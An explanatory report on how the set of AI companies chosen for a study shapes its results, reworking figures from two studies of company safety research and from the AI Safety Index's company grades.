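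The chatbot test depends least on money. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia are among the richest companies in the world, but their best language models rank 120th or lower on Arena. Moonshot has far less money and is level with OpenAI there. Still, every company that passes the chatbot test has enormous computing power, so money seems nearly necessary, though not sufficient, for reaching the top.

The four tests therefore provide about two pieces of evidence. Training compute, citations and peer usage mostly show whether a company has the resources and reputation of a leading developer, while chatbot quality shows what it has achieved with them. A researcher who simply adds up passes may count resources and reputation up to three times but results only once. That favours Microsoft, which may pass three tests without a competitive chatbot, over Moonshot, which has a competitive chatbot but may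 pass none.

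## Does the choice of companies change what a study finds?

Leaving one company out of a study can reverse its main result or hardly change it, depending on the company. An index of companies' safety practices and two studies of their safety research include enough data to test this.

### Two studies of safety research

Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI into 11 categories. Human feedback was the largest category, with 31 papers (39%) on better ways of using people's judgements to train models. Another 19 papers (24%) were about interpretability, the attempt to work out how a model reasons from the numbers inside it. Ten were about making models robust to unusual inputs, and nine were about testing for dangerous properties. None were about multi-agent safety, which concerns the risks that arise when AI systems interact.

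They also considered whether companies had commercial or legal reasons to do more work in each category. They concluded that three areas might progress slowly without help from governments, philanthropists or universities: multi-agent safety, "safety by design" (finding training methods that are safer from the start than today's) and "model organisms" (simple models that researchers build to misbehave so they can study the problem).

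Strauss and colleagues added Meta and Microsoft and compared the five companies with six American universities. The only reason they give for choosing these 11 institutions is their "significant research contributions". They called the five "leading AI companies" in 2025 and "frontier AI companies" in the version published in the journal *IEEE Access* in 2026, although the data still ended in March 2025. The later label doesn't fit the sample well, because Microsoft still has no competitive chatbot and Meta's chief executive dates its first frontier model to October 2026.

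They found 9,439 papers on generative AI, mostly by searching titles and abstracts for terms such as "language model". A second keyword search and a check by an AI model narrowed these to 1,178 papers on safety or reliability, 795 from the universities and 383 from the companies.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for their safety papers than any of the universities did, but only Google DeepMind published more safety papers than every university. The companies concentrated on testing and alignment (making models behave as people intend), while the universities paid more attention to ethics and bias. About 4% of the companies' generative AI papers dealt with high-risk uses or problems such as medicine, finance and misinformation, compared with 6% of the universities'.

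| | Delaney and colleagues | Strauss and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | The same three, Meta and Microsoft |
| Period | January 2022 to July 2024 | January 2020 to March 2025 |
| Subject | Technical research on developing safe AI | Technical and policy research, before and after release |
| Papers credited to a company | On its website, or first author works there | Any author works there, with credit split |
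| Google | DeepMind, plus Google Brain after the 2023 merger | All of Google |
| Company papers on safety | 80 | 383 |

### Which differences come from the choice of firms?

Testing is much more prominent in the five-company study. Adding Meta and Microsoft may explain part of this, since they supplied 28% of the companies' generative AI papers, but the studies also define testing differently, which probably explains more. Strauss and colleagues count general performance benchmarks as testing, whereas Delaney and colleagues count only tests for dangerous abilities or intentions and put robustness in a separate category.

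The years a study covers also matter, because the field is growing and changing quickly. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used an AI model to classify every paper accepted at three major machine-learning conferences, and found 101 safety papers in 2023, 370 in 2024 and 744 in 2025. Robustness to deliberate attacks was the largest topic until interpretability overtook it in 2023. A study that starts in 2020 would therefore probably find a different mix of topics from one that starts in 2022, even if both covered the same companies.

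The studies also differ in how they decide which papers belong to a company. In the conference data, Google DeepMind led 42 safety papers but contributed to 107, so a study that counts only papers led by a company's staff could miss more than half of the papers they contributed to.

This only partly explains why the 2024 study found no papers on multi-agent safety. DeepMind, which was in the sample, has a team for game theory and multi-agent research, and Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that it had already published relevant work. Their search missed this work for reasons such as a first author from outside DeepMind or a title without the right keywords ("Melting Pot 2.0", for example).

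Multi-agent safety is also a rare topic across the field, accounting for only 45 of the 2,328 safety papers (1.9%) in the conference data. If companies wrote about it at the same rate, there would still be about a one-in-five chance that a sample of 80 papers included none on the topic.

Correcting the search can change a study's results as much as choosing different companies might. The uncorrected version of the 2024 study included 61 papers, with 34% on human feedback and 28% on interpretability. In the corrected version, which covers the same three companies and period, the shares are 39% and 24%.

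Strauss and colleagues say their findings broadly confirm the earlier study's. However, they took some of their Anthropic and OpenAI papers from that study's dataset, so the two studies are not fully independent.

### How much depends on one company?

Interpretability's high share in the 2024 study is largely due to Anthropic, which wrote 12 of the 17 interpretability papers in the uncorrected version. Excluding Anthropic would leave five such papers out of at most 49, and their share would fall below the original 28% unless Anthropic wrote at least 44 of all 61 papers, which seems unlikely. Delaney and colleagues suggest that interest in interpretability may reflect Anthropic's values and history more than incentives that all companies share.

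Anthropic's lead may also come partly from how companies publish their research. A reader commenting online on *IAPS Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* complained that it had missed about half of Google DeepMind's interpretability work. One of its authors replied that most of the missing papers didn't have the search keywords in their titles and weren't linked from DeepMind's website. The study also counted as papers whatever each company called papers. It included Anthropic's "Circuit Updates" because Anthropic's website called them papers, but Google DeepMind might not have used that word for similar posts.

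Readers can use Strauss and colleagues' citation totals to repeat one of their main comparisons with each company left out in turn. The totals cover all generative AI papers, not only those on safety, and split the credit for joint work.

| Companies included | Total citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 119,845 | 78 |
| Without Anthropic | 111,718 | 76 |
| Without Microsoft | 107,872 | 93 |
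| Without Meta | 107,261 | 73 |
| Without OpenAI | 102,136 | 70 |
| Without Meta and Microsoft | 95,288 | 87 |
| Without Google DeepMind | 50,392 | 90 |
| *Six universities, for comparison* | *78,858* | *22* |

The five companies have 52% more citations than the six universities. The companies still lead without Meta and Microsoft, which leaves the three companies in the 2024 study. Without Google DeepMind, the universities lead, and adding the OpenAI paper with 13,000 citations that the data omit would not change that.

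The average number of citations per paper depends less on which companies are included. Company papers average at least three times as many citations as university papers whichever company is left out, so a researcher could use any of these sets to argue that company research has more influence per paper.

Google DeepMind also wrote 63% of the company papers, so it strongly affects the finding that only 4% of them dealt with high-risk uses and problems. That 4% is 67 of 1,527 papers, after splitting the credit for joint work. The share at the other four companies could be anywhere from 0%, if Google DeepMind wrote all 67, to 12%, if it wrote none, so the combined figure is weak evidence about Microsoft or Meta.

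### What the AI Safety Index shows

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is easier to recalculate because it scores every company. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded companies in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance, using evidence up to 3 June. A company's overall score is the average of its six area scores, where an A+ is worth 4.3, a C+ is worth 2.3 and an F is worth 0. Removing one company leaves the other scores unchanged because the experts grade against fixed standards instead of ranking the companies.

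| Company | Summer 2026 score | Summer 2026 grade | Winter 2025 grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not included |

The nine companies average 1.27, just below a D+. The top three, which are also the three in the 2024 study, average 2.32, a C+. The averages for other reasonable lists fall between these two.

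| Companies included | Average score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI | 2.32 |
| Those three and Meta, which pass all four tests in this reference | 2.07 |
| Google, Meta and Anthropic, the top three companies in Arena's text votes in mid-November | 2.00 |
| The five American companies | 1.78 |
| The six companies in the index's first edition | 1.63 |
| All nine | 1.27 |

The average of 2.32 covers the three companies that researchers most often treat as leaders. The average of 1.27 describes a typical company on the Institute's list, which includes Mistral mainly to represent Europe. A journalist could correctly use the index to report that "leading AI companies get a C+ for safety" or that they get a D, depending on which companies count as leading.

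Neither average describes the safety practices behind the chatbot a typical person uses, because neither weights companies by their number of users. Doing so would give OpenAI far more influence than Mistral. An average may also be the wrong statistic for a study of catastrophic risk, since one careless company with a very capable model could cause a disaster however careful the others are. Such a study should report the lowest scores among the companies able to build dangerous models.

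### How a list can bias the results

A common mistake is to study the companies with the most available information and then generalise to the whole industry. Finke's *How much of AI labs' research is safety* analyses publications by OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. It leaves out other companies on the grounds that they lack similarly convenient lists of publications and are less important. That is reasonable for a quick analysis, but companies with well-organised publication pages may also take research more seriously than others.

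The AI Safety Index suggests how large this bias could be. The five companies that answered the Future of Life Institute's survey have the five highest scores, averaging 1.83, while the four that did not answer average 0.58. Part of the gap may come from the grading method, because answering the survey is one of the index's 37 indicators and the answers give the graders more evidence. More careful companies may also be more willing to answer. In either case, a study of only the companies that cooperated would make the industry look better than it is.

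The AI Disclosures Project, the research group behind the five-company study, generalised too far when summarising its results. Its summary, *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), calls neglect of problems after release a "systematic, industry-wide pattern". The study covered only five American companies, and the pattern could be much weaker or stronger at others.

The same summary says that 96% of corporate "safety" outputs deal only with concerns before release, but the study's figure is a share of all generative AI papers. The companies had about 255 safety papers after splitting the credit for joint work. If all 67 papers on high-risk uses and problems were also safety papers, they would make up 26% of the safety papers, compared with 4% of all generative AI papers. Changing the denominator could therefore affect the result more than adding another company.

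Another mistake is to choose companies by a trait that is closely related to the result. Strauss and colleagues selected institutions for their research contributions and then found that the companies among them were highly influential. The comparison with universities is still informative, because they chose the universities in the same way. But they also conclude that research is "highly concentrated within a handful" of companies. To show that, they would need data on everyone outside their sample, including other companies and universities.

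A study of safety practices has a similar problem if it takes its list of companies from safety researchers. These researchers may know Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind best because they share those companies' founding concern about AI risks. The three companies' high scores would then be less surprising, and weak evidence of how companies with other origins behave.

Old lists also miss newcomers, which may differ from established companies. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, the three companies that joined the index after its first edition, average 0.56. If the Institute had kept its original list, the overall average would be 1.63, and readers would not know that several newer competitors scored much lower.

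### Comparing results when the list changes

Adding companies makes it harder to compare results over time. When grades are converted to numbers, the average falls from 1.41 in Winter 2025, when the index covered eight companies, to 1.00 in Summer 2026, when it covered nine. The summer average for the original eight is 1.13, so the addition of Mistral, the ninth company, accounts for about 30% of the apparent decline.

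These figures are rough because letter grades hide small differences. For instance, xAI's score of 0.65 becomes an F and counts as zero. The Future of Life Institute also added two indicators, on major safety incidents and military use, which may have lowered some grades without any change in a company's behaviour.

Most of the remaining decline comes from companies outside the top three, so a study of only the top three would have found little change. The average grade for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind fell only from 2.20 to 2.10, because OpenAI dropped from C+ to C. The average for the other five companies in both editions fell from 0.94 to 0.54, even though Meta improved.

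### Short lists and long lists

The best argument for a short list is that researchers can examine each company closely. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) covers only OpenAI, but tracks the language of its web articles and research publications from 2015 to 2025. It finds that safety and risk dominate the web articles, rising sharply after 2022, while ethics is rare throughout. The publications focus on policy in the late 2010s and turn to alignment more recently. Doing the same for nine companies would take much more work, and some of them haven't existed long enough to have a ten-year record.

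A short list may also suit a study's question better. If a researcher wants to know how developers protect the public from the most capable models, including a company whose models are two years behind could make the answer less clear. Delaney and colleagues wanted to help funders avoid duplicating companies' work, so they probably didn't lose much by leaving out companies that do little safety research. Leaving out Meta and Microsoft is harder to justify this way, because they have the money and staff to do such research.

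A short list does not always make companies easier to compare, although people sometimes defend short lists for that reason. Finke compared 59 blog posts from OpenAI and 86 from Anthropic with 233 papers from DeepMind. The safety share of Anthropic's posts appeared to fall over time, but a reader pointed out that the company publishes many safety posts on a separate website that the analysis had not searched. Another reader noted that DeepMind publishes much scientific work unrelated to chatbots, which lowers its safety share.

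Including more companies lets researchers test explanations for poor safety practices. The three failing grades in the index went to one company each from the United States, China and Europe, so region alone cannot explain poor practices. A study of only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI could not have shown this. It would also be of little use for testing whether richer companies behave better, because all three are rich.

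When a study covers more companies, the amount of evidence varies more between them. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice, and it gives its graders background on Chinese regulation so that they don't judge Chinese companies only by Western habits of disclosure. A long list with thin evidence about half the companies can mislead readers more than a short one, especially if they take missing information as proof that a company does nothing.

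Researchers can study a few companies in depth and also check one or two easily measured results across a wider group.

### How to report the choice

Researchers should state their inclusion rule and the date they applied it. "We studied the leading AI companies" is too vague to check. A better version would be "We included every company whose best model was within 12 months of the leader's on the Epoch Capabilities Index on 16 June 2026." Researchers should choose the rule before they see the results, because otherwise they may be tempted to pick the list that produces the most striking finding.

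Researchers should also name the companies that narrowly missed inclusion and explain why. Delaney and colleagues named theirs in a footnote but did not say which criteria each one failed.

The most informative check is to repeat the main analysis with a wider set, including companies that narrowly missed inclusion. If that would take too long, researchers can at least repeat it leaving out each company in turn, which needs no new data. They should also report each company's results alongside the totals so that readers can try other combinations. Both research teams published their code, which makes it easier for others to run these checks.

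A study that runs for several years should report one series for the companies included from the start, to show how they have changed, and another for the companies on the current list, to show how things stand now.

If a result depends on which companies are included, researchers should state this in the main text. For the five-company study, one sentence would have been enough: "The companies' papers received 52% more citations in total than the universities' papers, but this lead disappears without Google DeepMind."
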